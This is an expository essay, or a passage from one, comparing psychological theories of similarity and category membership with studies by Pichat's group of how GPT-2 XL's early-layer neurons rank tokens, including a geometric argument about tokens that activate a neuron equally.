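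Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* compares this with medicine. Doctors often begin with a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that tend to occur together, and patients can be more or less typical cases. If researchers then discover an infection that causes the symptoms, doctors can define the disease by the infection. The borderline cases are then patients whose test results are unclear, rather than patients who have only some of the symptoms. Murphy and Medin in effect treat everyday concepts like diseases with a known or suspected cause, whereas Hampton thinks most of them are still like syndromes.

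Experiments show that people give special weight to causes. In 2001 Woo-kyoung Ahn and Martin Dennis described cases in which feature A caused feature B, which caused feature C. Participants compared such a case with two others, one that shared only A with it and one that shared both B and C. The case that shared A was chosen by 75% when the question was which belonged in the same category, and by 56% when it was which was more similar. Causes therefore matter to both judgements, but more to category membership.

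Defenders of similarity can accept this. Hampton points out that prototype theory is not limited to visible features. A delicious mushroom and a deadly one may look almost the same, but people who know this give great weight to whatever small sign tells them apart. A whale looks like a fish but has lungs and warm blood, so anyone who compares it carefully with fish and with mammals will find it more like a mammal, without needing a theory of evolution. Hampton calls this kind of resemblance "deep similarity".

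The reply works against critics who equate similarity with appearance. It is weaker against Murphy and Medin's original question, because people need some reason to count lungs for more than fins, and knowledge of what lungs do seems a likely one. If so, similarity and theory are not really competing explanations, because a theory sets how much each feature counts and a comparison using those weights determines category membership.

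### Halfway between a quarter and a pizza

In 1989 Lance Rips tried to show that people can judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. Participants stated the size of the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of, then imagined a round object halfway between those sizes. If they had said 1 inch and 5 inches, the object was 3 inches across. One group decided whether it was more likely to be a quarter or a pizza, another judged which it was more similar to, and a third judged which it was more typical of. Rips used several such pairs, each with one category that varied little and one that varied a lot.

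Hampton reports that 63% of the category judgements favoured the variable category (pizza), while 69% of the similarity judgements favoured the fixed one (the quarter). Typicality judgements were nearly even, with 54% favouring the fixed category. If people simply chose the category that the object resembled more, both the category and similarity majorities would have favoured the same one. Rips explains the difference by proposing that people use knowledge beyond resemblance, in this case that quarters have to be a certain size and pizzas do not.

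The similarity judgements themselves are easy to explain. Thibaut and Myriam Dupont point out in *Dissociation between categorization and similarity judgments* that every quarter is about 2 inches smaller than the object, while only the smallest pizzas are 2 inches larger and the rest are larger still. The object is therefore halfway between the edges of the categories but much nearer in size to the typical quarter than to the typical pizza.

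Hampton explains why people still chose pizza by proposing that categories can have different thresholds. An object may have to be extremely similar to the prototype to count as a quarter, but only vaguely similar to count as a pizza. Suppose that quarters typically differ from 1 inch by 0.02 inches, and pizzas from an average of 12 inches by 3 inches. A 3-inch object then differs from a quarter by 100 times the usual variation, but from an average pizza by only 3 times. People can learn how much a category varies by seeing its members, so they don't need a theory of coins to set the thresholds.

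This saves Hampton's model, but it means that people don't always choose the category whose prototype an item resembles more, because they also take the category's variability into account. Nosofsky's model would need a similar change. With one decay rate for both categories, it predicts that people will choose the quarter, because all the quarters are close to the item and most pizzas are far from it.

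The result also depends on small details of the experiment. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated it in 1994 and at first found no difference between the two kinds of judgement. Rips had asked participants to think aloud, and when Smith and Sloman did so too, the difference returned. The variable category was favoured in 67% of category judgements and 50% of similarity judgements, so similarity this time favoured neither side. When they added the single detail that the object was silver in colour, the difference disappeared again, with 77% of participants putting the object with the quarters and 74% judging it more similar to them.

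Smith and Sloman concluded that people apply a rule about size mainly when they reason explicitly and have no other information. This fits their data, but Thibaut and colleagues later interpreted the silver object differently. People may think that a quarter has to be both silver and the right size, since a coin made of the wrong metal would be a fake. If so, describing the object as silver added a second necessary feature, and the experiment did not show that people let resemblance override a rule.

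Rips and Allan Collins reported a related result in 1993 with categories whose distributions have two peaks, such as the heights of a group of ten-year-olds and their fathers. People who saw graphs of such distributions judged someone of average height to be the most typical of the group, but less likely to belong to it than someone as tall as a typical child or a typical father. Nosofsky's model predicts the likelihood judgements well, because few stored members are near the average, but it does not predict the typicality judgements. A simple prototype model predicts typicality but not likelihood. Hampton notes that the graphs strongly encouraged people to reason about frequencies, which they may not do when they decide whether something is a fruit.

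### Birds that turn into insects

In another of Rips's experiments, participants read about a creature that looked and behaved like a bird until contact with toxic waste turned it into something like an insect. It still mated with one of its original kind, and their young were normal birds. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), participants rated the changed creature at about 7.1 for typicality, which is closer to insect, but at about 4.5 for category membership, which is slightly closer to bird.

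Rips also told a version in which the change was a normal part of growing up. People judged the young, birdlike form to be more typical of a bird but slightly more likely to be an insect. Variability cannot explain these results, because the birds and insects were the same in both stories and only the cause of the change differed. Many psychologists took the experiment to show that people are essentialists, who believe that a hidden inner nature makes an animal what it is.

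However, the average membership ratings were close to the middle of the scale, and an average of 4.5 can come from moderate ratings or from a mix of high and low ones. Hampton and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 students and looked at each person's answers. The average membership rating was 4.8, but the students fell into two groups that this average did not describe. Twelve consistently said the accident had changed what kind of animal the creature was, and the other 20 mostly said it had not.

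In both experiments the same people had judged typicality and membership, and they may have felt that the two questions called for different answers. When Hampton and his colleagues put the two questions to separate groups, the gap between typicality and membership disappeared. Of the 32 students who judged membership, 19 consistently went by the creature's appearance and behaviour, and only 8 answered like essentialists. The wording of the question also matters. In an unpublished experiment with Rips's stories, Goldstone asked people to consider all the available information when judging similarity, and their similarity judgements then agreed with their category judgements.

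The experiment shows that some people, under some conditions, let parentage outweigh resemblance. There is also evidence that resemblance influences people when it shouldn't. Hampton told participants about a creature whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Hampton had meant such cases to be clear examples in which appearance would make no difference, but appearance still influenced the answers after Hampton had revised the materials and instructions through four repetitions of the experiment.

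People's category judgements also break simple rules of logic in ways that similarity could explain. Many people agree that a blackboard is school furniture and that school furniture is furniture, but deny that a blackboard is furniture. In another study, 80% of one group called tree houses buildings, while everyone in a second group put them among "dwellings that are not buildings". A fixed definition of "building" would not allow both answers. The inconsistency is less surprising if people compare a tree house with a different prototype each time.

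### Moffos and quipis

In all these studies, experimenters can't be sure which features of a zebra or a coin their participants regard as essential. Thibaut and two colleagues avoided this problem by teaching students in Liège two invented categories of drawings, with names such as "moffo" and "quipi". Every drawing had four legs, arranged as one and three in one category and as two and two in the other, a difference that was hard to spot. Six of the ten drawings in each category also had a conspicuous top, mushroom-shaped in one category and angular in the other.

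Once the students could sort all the drawings correctly, they saw new ones that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. Ten of 11 students sorted at least nine of these ten drawings by their legs, but judged them more similar to the category with the matching top. Half of the students sorted first and half judged similarity first. Sorting still followed the legs and similarity judgements still followed the top when only each student's first task was counted, so a wish to vary their answers does not explain the difference.

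With another 11 students, the researchers put one drawing with the wrong top into each category during training. Only two of these students showed the split, and the rest went by the legs even when judging similarity. The rest may never have noticed which top usually went with which category. When 11 other students sorted the drawings freely before training, which drew their attention to the tops, nine showed the split.

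This result seems better evidence than the pizza or the transformed bird, because the difference is large and appears in most individuals, and nobody had theories about the inner nature of moffos. The students had just learned that the legs were a perfect guide and the tops an imperfect one. Still, the training required them to be right every time, which rewards finding a rule, and people rarely learn what furniture is in this way.

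### Categories built around a goal

In 1983, Lawrence Barsalou described categories that people put together for a purpose, such as birthday presents for one's mother or things to take on a camping trip. A torch, a tin of beans and a sleeping bag have little in common except that they are useful when camping. Giving the dimension "useful when camping" an attention weight of 1 would make them all similar, but that similarity would not explain why they belong to the category, because the dimension only restates the category.

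These categories also have better and worse members, depending on how close they are to an ideal rather than to the average. For someone on a diet, the ideal food would have no calories, even if no such food exists, so a good example is a food with very few. In later experiments, Barsalou found that an item's closeness to such an ideal predicted how good an example people judged it to be, but its resemblance to the other members did not.

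Hampton accepts that similarity does not explain Barsalou's goal-based categories, and groups them with explicitly defined ones such as triangles. He argues that people can reason from a definition or a goal, but that most find this hard and rely on similarity in everyday use. Barsalou's examples therefore refute the claim that similarity explains all categories. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it explains categories such as fruit or furniture, which people learn gradually from many examples rather than by setting a goal.

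### Fixed and flexible weights

A fixed measure of similarity, which gives each pair of items one value whatever the category or question, cannot explain category membership in general. Nosofsky had to change the attention weights from task to task even with 16 simple items, and the students in Liège needed one set of weights to sort the drawings and another to judge their similarity. The cosine between two embeddings is a fixed measure because it does not depend on the category.

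Similarity explains category membership much better if the weights on features can change. Nosofsky and Johansen show in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a single exemplar model can reproduce a wide range of results that other researchers had taken as evidence for separate systems of rules or prototypes. A person who puts all the weight on the arrangement of the legs will sort the drawings just as if they were following a rule about legs.

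But a model that can reproduce rule-following is hard to refute by finding people who follow rules. In the earlier example with size and colour, moving the weight from one dimension to the other changes the probability of A from 0.12 to 0.88, so an experimenter could find a weight that fits whether people chose A 30% or 80% of the time. Deep similarity is even more flexible, since it allows new dimensions as well as new weights. If parentage is a dimension, Rips's changed creature is similar to a bird after all. Hahn and Chater (1998) describe the same difficulty for both similarity and rule accounts, which come in so many kinds that the two are hard to tell apart by experiment.

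Researchers can address this problem by fixing as much of the model as possible before looking at the category judgements. Hahn and colleagues (2003) argue that the best answer to the criticism that similarity is vague is a record of successful predictions from explicit measures of it. Nosofsky's experiments partly meet this standard. The positions of the items came from a separate task, and in each categorisation task a single set of weights had to fit the answers to all 16 items, which would be difficult if the model were wrong.

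Hampton also measured typicality and membership separately to test the threshold account, and 36 items fell well away from the predicted curve. Hampton then asked 20 students in Chicago about all the items, and their answers explained part of the variation in membership that typicality had not. People accepted items more often than predicted if the items were unfamiliar or were members "only technically speaking". They accepted items less often than predicted if the items were technically not members, or were parts or properties of members rather than members. The technical distinctions mattered for animals, birds, fish and insects, but not for artefacts such as clothing and vehicles. One would expect this if people had learned in biology lessons to overrule resemblance for animals such as whales, but had learned no comparable theory for artefacts such as furniture.

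## The question put to the neurons of GPT-2 XL

In October and November 2024, Pichat's group published two studies on whether tokens that activate a neuron to nearly the same degree are also similar to each other. The group used activation records that OpenAI had released in 2023 for a different purpose.

### OpenAI's records

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran GPT-2 XL on random 64-token passages from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation for every token, so that GPT-4 could describe each neuron from the five passages that activated it most. GPT-4 received each passage as a list, which EleutherAI, a research group that later developed a cheaper version of the method, describes as having one token per line with its activation beside it.

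To score a description, Bills and colleagues gave it back to GPT-4 without the activations and had GPT-4 predict how strongly each token would activate the neuron. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the recorded activations. Pichat and colleagues report that the average score was only 0.15 and that scores fell in deeper layers. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low.

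*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a stricter test. A description passes only if the neuron activates for everything the description covers and for nothing else, and if altering the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and altering the neurons had little or none of the expected effect.

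Pichat's group used only the activations, so mistakes in the descriptions do not affect its results. But most of the descriptions fail, which suggests that many neurons have no category that people could easily name.

### Ninety-nine pairs per neuron

Pichat and colleagues studied the first two layers (0 and 1), which have 6,400 neurons each. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They thought five passages would show only a narrow part of a neuron's category, and that tokens much further down the list would hardly belong to it.

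They ranked the 100 tokens by activation and paired each one with the next, which gives 99 pairs per neuron and over 600,000 pairs per layer. For neuron 113 of layer 1, for example, "tobacco" is paired with "Croatia". For every pair they calculated the cosine between the two tokens' embeddings, using GPT-2 XL's initial embeddings and, separately, those of three other embedding models, from Alibaba, Mixedbread and WhereIsAI. They gave GPT-2 XL's embeddings the most weight because the other models split text into tokens differently.

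### Equal activations, unrelated words

In the October study, the cosines averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1, which Pichat and colleagues consider low because both are below 0.5. This argument depends on the choice of embeddings, because the corresponding averages in the other three embedding spaces were between 0.53 and 0.59. They trust GPT-2 XL's embeddings more because the cosines vary more from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.16 against 0.07 to 0.09. They did not calculate an average for tokens with very different activations, so there is no baseline to compare the 0.38 with.

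On average, 47 tokens per neuron in layer 0 and 35 in layer 1 had the same activation as the next token, to two decimal places. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.375 in layer 0 and 0.406 in layer 1, slightly below the averages for all pairs. It should have been especially high if tokens with closer activations were more similar.

In neuron 113, for example, "Denmark", "vanilla" and "Switzerland" tied with an activation of 2.25. Other ties included "rye" with "Gentleman", "pubs" with "gluten" and "Presbyter" with "Vanilla". Some tied tokens are related, such as "alcoholism" and "nicotine", or "whiskey" and "Tobacco". To a human reader, the neuron seems to respond to drink, tobacco, sweet flavours and European countries, with no obvious order among them.

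The statistical tests of these ties are less convincing than the examples. In every neuron, the average cosine of the tied pairs was below the third quartile, the value that separates the top quarter of the neuron's cosines from the rest. This is weak evidence, because the average of almost any ordinary selection of pairs would also be below it. Another test checked whether the gap between the tied pairs' cosines and the neuron's highest cosine was larger than the first quartile. It was larger in about 80% of neurons with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, but in only 3% to 22% with the other three embedding models. The first quartile is much higher in those three spaces, which makes the test harder to pass for reasons unrelated to the neurons.

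Pichat and colleagues also looked for sudden breaks in the ranking, where a token is very unlike the next one. Using a standard rule for outliers, they found about one break for every seven neurons, and they accept that breaks this extreme are marginal. They then used a looser definition, which counted any pair of adjacent tokens whose cosine similarity fell in the lowest tenth of the neuron's range. About 5% of pairs met this definition, but every neuron must have at least one such pair, because its lowest cosine always falls in that tenth.

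Some of these breaks may come from how GPT-2 XL splits words. Neuron 16 in layer 0 had ten outlier pairs, including "behaves" with "adop", "Gets" with "overwhel" and "retrie" with "Takes". All ten pairs include a piece of a word, and nearly all the tokens are verbs or the beginnings of verbs. The neuron's category looks quite uniform, so the low cosines probably reflect the difference between the embeddings of whole words and fragments.

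### The strongest tokens are more alike

In November, Pichat and colleagues used the same pairs to examine whether similarity changes as activation rises. For each neuron, they compared the 21 pairs that had the lowest activations with the 21 that had the highest. They also calculated a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

| GPT-2 XL's embeddings | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
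| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine of the 21 lowest pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Average cosine of the 21 highest pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Average rank correlation of activation and cosine | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Neurons with a positive correlation | 74% | 81% |
| Neurons with a statistically significant correlation | 33% | 40% |

Cosines therefore tend to be higher among the tokens that activate a neuron most, and the other three embedding models gave the same result. Very low cosines were also rarer at higher activations. In layer 0, 34% of these outliers were in the quarter of the ranking with the lowest activations and 14% were in the quarter with the highest.

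The tendency is weak in a typical neuron. A random pair from the top 21 has a higher cosine than a random pair from the bottom 21 roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With 99 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the average neuron's correlation is well below that. Still, only about 5% of neurons would reach significance by chance, so the relationship is probably real in many of them.

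The researchers' graphs look much more orderly, because each point is an average over all 6,400 neurons. The average cosine rises slowly over the first 40 ranks, faster up to rank 80 and then steeply, to 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1. Averaging 6,400 independent values divides the standard deviation by 80, the square root of 6,400. A standard deviation of 0.16 therefore falls to 0.002, so even a faint trend will look almost perfectly regular.

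### Several sub-categories in one neuron

Pichat and colleagues explain both results by proposing that a neuron combines several sub-categories from neurons in the previous layer. Tokens with moderate activations usually belong to only one of these sub-categories, and neighbours in the ranking may belong to different ones. Tokens with very high activations belong to several at once, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ.

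*How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the group, gives an example. One neuron responds to weapons, such as "grenade", "sword" and "knife", and another to kitchen utensils, such as "spatula", "colander" and "knife". Suppose that a neuron in the next layer adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1. If "grenade" scores 4 as a weapon and 0 as a utensil, its total is 4. If "spatula" scores 0 and 4, its total is also 4, although the two have little in common. "Knife" and "cleaver", which are alike, each total 6 if they score 3 on both.

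This explanation fits the results, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A token that scored 7 as a weapon and 0 as a utensil would outrank the knife while belonging to only one sub-category. Tokens can also belong to both sub-categories without being similar. The paper's third example of an overlap, besides the knife and the cleaver, is "mortar", which is on both lists because the word has two meanings, and a mortar that fires shells is not much like a cleaver.

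Pichat and colleagues suggest that the most strongly activating tokens are prototypes of the neuron's category in Rosch's sense, and that the perfect prototype would be an imaginary token with the highest possible weighted sum. Such a token would be an extreme, whereas the prototype in the simplest psychological models is an average. The imaginary token is more like the ideals in Barsalou's goal-based categories, such as a diet food with no calories. The researchers also compare neurons' categories to Barsalou's, because training shapes the neurons' categories for the goal of predicting the next token.

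The researchers expect the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly to be similar by human standards, rather than by some standard of the network's own. They reason that the model has to produce text that makes sense to people, so its categories must partly match human ones. They also doubt that "polysemantic" fairly describes a neuron like number 113. Any abstract category brings together things that once seemed separate, and people may call a neuron polysemantic only because they have no matching category of their own. If so, however, a low cosine between two tokens no longer shows that they fall into different sub-categories, since they may share something the cosine does not measure.

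### From layer 0 to layer 1

To find the sub-categories, *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* next takes the ten layer 0 neurons most strongly connected to each layer 1 neuron and looks for tokens in the top 100 of both layers' neurons. A token activated the layer 1 neuron more strongly if more of the ten had it in their top 100 and if their connections were stronger, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 0.999.

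These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of them compare averages over thousands of neurons, which removes nearly all the scatter. The researchers also point out that some relationship of this kind follows from a neuron computing a weighted sum. That sum is less direct than their explanation implies. A neuron in layer 1 receives a vector of 1,600 numbers rather than each layer 0 neuron's activation separately, and the vector also carries the token's original embedding and whatever the attention parts of the two layers have added. The ten strongest connections therefore account for only part of its activation.

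One example in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) starts with neuron 372 in layer 0, which responds to legal vocabulary. GPT-4o sorted the neuron's 100 tokens into five groups: legal terms, accusations, claims and charges, legal actions, and legal roles. Neuron 121 in layer 1 is strongly connected to neuron 372 but shares only some of its tokens, including "charges", "claims", "accusations" and "alleging". The shared tokens come from more than one of the five groups, and together they look like a new sub-category, legal allegations.

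A second neuron in layer 0 contributes speculative claims, with tokens such as "rumor", "infamous" and "allegedly". Some tokens, including "claim" and "allegedly", appear in both contributions. Pichat and colleagues interpret the resulting category of neuron 121 as unverified assertions. The labels come from GPT-4o and, as *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* warns, need not correspond to anything in the network. But the example shows how a layer could form a category that was not already present in the previous layer.

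The group calls this selection of tokens "clipping" and studies it in *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025). According to the group's summary in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, the selected tokens were fewer than the original 100 and more alike. Their smaller number is unsurprising because they are drawn from the 100, but their greater similarity gives some support to the idea of sub-categories. According to the same summary, the selected tokens did not form a continuous stretch of activations in either layer, so a layer 1 neuron doesn't simply take over the top of a layer 0 neuron's ranking.

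### Zones of activation

If a neuron contains several sub-categories, each might have its own range of activations, in which case a token's activation would identify its sub-category. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*.

The researchers first divided each neuron's 100 tokens into five clusters by meaning and checked whether the clusters had different average activations. When they formed the clusters from GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the averages differed significantly in 21% of the neurons tested in layer 0 and 31% in layer 1. When GPT-4 formed the clusters, the figures were 18% and 30%. Each test covered only about 2,000 neurons per layer, because the rest had some clusters that were too small.

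The clusters also overlapped heavily. The researchers counted the tokens from any cluster that fell between a given cluster's lowest and highest activations. On average, this range contained between 4.5 and 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. If the 100 tokens were split equally among five clusters, a ratio of 5 would mean that every cluster spanned the whole ranking. Twenty tokens placed at random would span about 92 of the 100 ranks on average, a ratio of 4.6. By this measure, the clusters are about as mixed as they would be by chance, although the measure is crude because a single stray token can stretch the range.

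The researchers then reversed the analysis, dividing the tokens into four equal groups by activation and averaging the cosines between all the tokens in each group. The average rose from 0.35 in the least active group to 0.39 in the most active group in layer 0, and from 0.38 to 0.43 in layer 1. More than half of the rise came between the third group and the top one. Pichat and colleagues conclude that activation and meaning are related only for the most strongly activating tokens, and they call even that relationship "tenuous".

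They also acknowledge, as an objection to their own method, that the relationship might be stronger if they measured similarity with the vectors that reach each layer instead of the initial embeddings. This seems a good suggestion, since the group's results so far don't rule out that tokens like "Denmark" and "vanilla" have become more alike, in some respect that affects neuron 113's activation, by the time they reach it.

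### Tokens and several sub-categories at once

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by checking whether strongly activating tokens are close to several sub-categories at once. For each of the ten layer 0 neurons most strongly connected to a layer 1 neuron, they treated the tokens that the two neurons shared as a sub-category. They then calculated each token's average cosine similarity with the members of each sub-category and averaged the results across sub-categories.

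The study compared the ten most active tokens with the ten least active in the 614 neurons that had enough shared tokens, fewer than a tenth of the layer. The most active tokens were closer to the sub-categories in 78% of these neurons. The difference was small, averaging 0.027, and was individually significant in only 23% of the neurons. Some of the difference may also come from the method. The average similarity to a sub-category seems to include all its tokens, so a member would be compared with itself, giving a cosine of 1. Strongly activating tokens belong to more sub-categories, which would raise their scores even if they were no closer to the other members.

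For each of 612 neurons with exactly three sub-categories, the group also ranked tokens by activation, then averaged across the neurons at each rank. In this average neuron, activation correlated with closeness to the three sub-categories at 0.78 to 0.85 by Kendall's tau, another measure of how far two orderings agree. Like the earlier graphs, these high values describe the average and not a typical neuron. The 23% figure better indicates how often the pattern is clear in a single neuron.

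Pichat and colleagues describe the sub-categories as axes of a space inside the neuron, on which each token has coordinates. In an analysis of another average neuron, with four sub-categories, a single underlying dimension accounted for 93.5% of the variation in closeness, which suggests that the axes point in much the same direction. They read this as a sign that the sub-categories partly converge. It fits less well with the claim that a neuron combines clearly different sub-categories. They report similar patterns in individual neurons.

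All these papers analyse the same model and the same lists of 100 tokens, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For instance, three of them report that similarity rises with activation, but this may be largely the same rise measured in three ways.

### An old model and its first two layers

GPT-2 XL is small and old by today's standards. Pichat and colleagues chose it because OpenAI had published its activations and because they considered larger models too complex for a first study. These results don't show whether neurons in recent models behave the same way.

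The two layers studied contain 12,800 neurons, about 4% of the model's total. They may not be typical of the rest, since earlier research the group cites found that early layers respond more to the forms of words, and later layers more to sentence structure and meaning. Most of the effects were slightly stronger in layer 1 than in layer 0, and the researchers wonder whether the effects keep growing with depth. Two layers are too few to establish a trend, and the relationship in the other 46 could be anything from much stronger to absent.

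Studying only 100 tokens per neuron may also hide part of the relationship. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even the lowest-ranked of the 100 is in the top 0.2%. Pichat and colleagues expect that a comparison with tokens outside the top 100 would show a much larger difference in similarity, but they did not test this.

Finally, averaging each token's activation over all its passages hides the effect of context, as with the neuron for the hypothetical "had". It can also favour rare tokens in the ranking, because an average over a few occurrences is more likely to be extreme. That may be one reason fragments such as "kinderg" and "overwhel" appear so often in the lists.

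## What closeness in membership implies about similarity

The October 2024 study of GPT-2 XL by Pichat and colleagues depends on the inference that, if similarity and degree of membership were related, tokens with close degrees of membership would probably be similar too. They found that tokens next to each other in a neuron's ranking are often dissimilar, and concluded that membership and similarity are largely independent. They also took the mismatch as a sign that a neuron's category, unlike a human one, is not unified. But the inference from close membership to similarity also fails for human categories, even if similarity alone determines membership.

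### Equally untypical birds

Suppose that people rate the penguin and the hummingbird as equally poor examples of a bird. In prototype theory, this means that the two are equally unlike the prototype, perhaps something like a robin, but they need not be like each other. If size were the only dimension, with the prototype at 0, the penguin at 3 and the hummingbird at −3, each bird would be 3 units from the prototype but 6 units from the other. By Shepard's exponential law with a decay rate of 1, each would have a similarity of 0.05 to the prototype and 0.002 to the other.

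Pichat and colleagues give an equivalent example when they introduce prototype theory. The prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4, one member has 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another has 7, 8, 3 and 4. They use the example to show that two members of a category need not share any property. But these two members match the prototype equally well, so by the study's reasoning they should be similar, even though they have no properties in common.

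In real categories, two items can be close in degree of membership without resembling each other. In Rosch and Mervis's lists, the five least typical vehicles were ranked next to one another but had very little in common. This is also consistent with exemplar theory, because two items can have the same total similarity to the remembered members by resembling different ones.

If membership depends on similarity to a prototype, then very similar tokens should have close activations, because two items that are 1 unit apart can differ by at most 1 unit in their distance from the prototype. But tokens with close activations need not be similar, just as two towns equally far from Paris may be on opposite sides of France.

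### Two tokens and one set of weights

If we take a neuron's weight vector as the prototype, we can use geometry to work out how far apart two tokens that activate it equally can be. This choice fits the imaginary token that Pichat and colleagues regard as the perfect prototype, because a vector pointing in the same direction as the weights gives a higher weighted sum than any other vector of the same length.

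Let w be the weight vector scaled to a length of 1, and let x and y be two tokens' vectors, also of length 1. Suppose that both have a cosine of a with w. Each then consists of a part along w and a remainder at right angles to it:

x = a w + √(1 − a²) u

y = a w + √(1 − a²) v

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 that give the directions of the two remainders. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, so

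cos(x, y) = a² + (1 − a²)(u·v)

The neuron's weighted sum depends on a but not on u or v, so tokens with the same activation can have remainders in any direction. If the remainders point in opposite directions, u·v is −1 and the cosine takes its lowest value, 2a² − 1. If they are at right angles, u·v is 0 and the cosine is a².

| Cosine of each token with the weights (a) | Lowest possible cosine between the tokens | Cosine if the remainders are at right angles |
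| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Two tokens that match the weights moderately well can therefore be very different, while two that match them closely have to be fairly similar.

The earlier example of weapons and utensils is a special case. "Grenade" at (4, 0) and "spatula" at (0, 4) each have a cosine of 0.71 with the weights (1, 1). Their cosine with each other is 0, the lowest possible for two tokens that each have a cosine of 0.71 with the weights. "Knife" at (3, 3) has a cosine of 1 with the weights, as would any other token pointing in the same direction. The calculation would be the same even if nobody could interpret the two dimensions.

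If the tokens have different cosines with the weights, a and b, and their remainders are at right angles, the cosine between them is a × b. Two tokens at 0.5 then have a cosine of 0.25, and a token at 0.6 has a cosine of 0.24 with one at 0.4. Making the activations equal hardly changes the cosine between the tokens, but raising both has a much larger effect, since two tokens at 0.6 have a cosine of 0.36.

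A single prototype therefore predicts both main findings on GPT-2 XL: tokens with equal activations are no more alike than other neighbours in the ranking, and strongly activating tokens are more alike than weakly activating ones. Tied tokens were slightly less alike than average, perhaps because ties are more common low in the ranking, where activations tend to be closer together.

The prediction can also match the size of the rise. If the remainders had an average cosine of 0.35, increasing a from 0.15 to 0.32 would produce almost exactly the rise in layer 0, from 0.364 to 0.417, so the tokens would not have to match the weights very well. These values were chosen to fit, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

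The rise in similarity is therefore not evidence that neurons merge several sub-categories, though they may. Better evidence would be cosines that fell into two groups, high within a sub-category and low between sub-categories. In the October study, Pichat and colleagues tested whether each neuron's cosines were compatible with a single bell curve. Depending on the test, this was true of 56% to 98% of layer 0 neurons. The result is weak evidence against sharply separated sub-categories, but with only 99 pairs per neuron, the tests could easily miss two overlapping groups.

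### What the neuron receives

This derivation has a gap because it applies to the vectors that reach the neuron, whereas the studies measured cosines between the tokens' initial embeddings. Before a neuron in layer 0 receives a token's vector, GPT-2 XL adds a vector for the token's position in the passage, then adds the output of the attention part. It normalises the result by subtracting the average of its numbers, dividing by their spread and rescaling each dimension by a trained factor.

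Normalisation makes the assumption of equal lengths more reasonable, but each of these steps can change the angle between two tokens. Two vectors could be nearly parallel when they reach the neuron even if their initial embeddings were at right angles, so the lower limit of 2a² − 1 does not strictly apply to the published cosines.

Some connection probably remains. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that the embedding is the start of a running total to which each layer adds, so it is still part of what later neurons receive. Yet the rise in similarity was slightly larger in layer 1 than in layer 0, where the model has added less and one would expect the initial embeddings to be a better guide. Perhaps the top tokens match the weights more closely in layer 1, or perhaps the geometry is only part of the explanation.

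### When is a cosine low?

The October study calls its average cosines low because they are below 0.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 1. It supports this with a test of whether more than half of the neurons have an average below 0.5. But the relation between membership and similarity doesn't imply that half of the neurons should have an average above 0.5.

Cosines between random vectors are usually far lower. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots them for vectors whose components follow a normal distribution. The cosines vary widely with 16 dimensions and less as the number of dimensions grows. With 1,600 dimensions, as in GPT-2 XL, their standard deviation is 1/√1,600, or 0.025, and about 95% are below 0.04. The average of 0.38 in layer 0 is extremely high by that standard. But the paper also shows that average cosines inside real language models are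 far above the random range, so 0 is not a fair reference value either.

Two other reference values in the October study have similar problems. The first is for "low" cosines, those in the lowest tenth of a neuron's range. Pichat and colleagues found that about 5% of cosines were low, and tested this against the 1% they expected if membership and similarity went together. But 1% is the smallest share possible, since every neuron has at least one pair with a low cosine. A bell curve with the average and spread reported for layer 0 would put 6% to 7% of pairs in this group, so low cosines were, if anything, slightly rarer than in an ordinary distribution.

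The other is the third quartile, which the study compared with the average cosine of tied tokens. In layer 0 the third quartile was 0.48. The average of 47 random pairs, about the number of ties per neuron, would typically be within 0.02 or 0.03 of the overall average of 0.38, so it would usually fall below the third quartile too. The gap between the tied pairs' average and the neuron's highest cosine is no more informative. It averaged 0.44, the same as the gap for all pairs, because the highest cosine averaged 0.82.

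### Random and frequency-matched pairs

The studies don't give the average cosine between unrelated tokens, which can be high if all embeddings point partly in the same direction. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of a shared vector and one unique to its token, and that all these vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Any two tokens then have a cosine of 0.5, even though they share only what all tokens share.

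GPT-Neo, a model built much like GPT-2, is an extreme example. The average cosine between its token embeddings is about 0.93, but subtracting the average embedding from each one lowers that figure to about 0.002.

Researchers now often measure this baseline before they interpret any cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the cosine over 10,000 random pairs in each layer. The paper also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is near 1 if the vectors share a dominant direction. For GPT-Neo's embeddings it is 11/11.4, or 0.96. When the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of the ratio, here 0.93.

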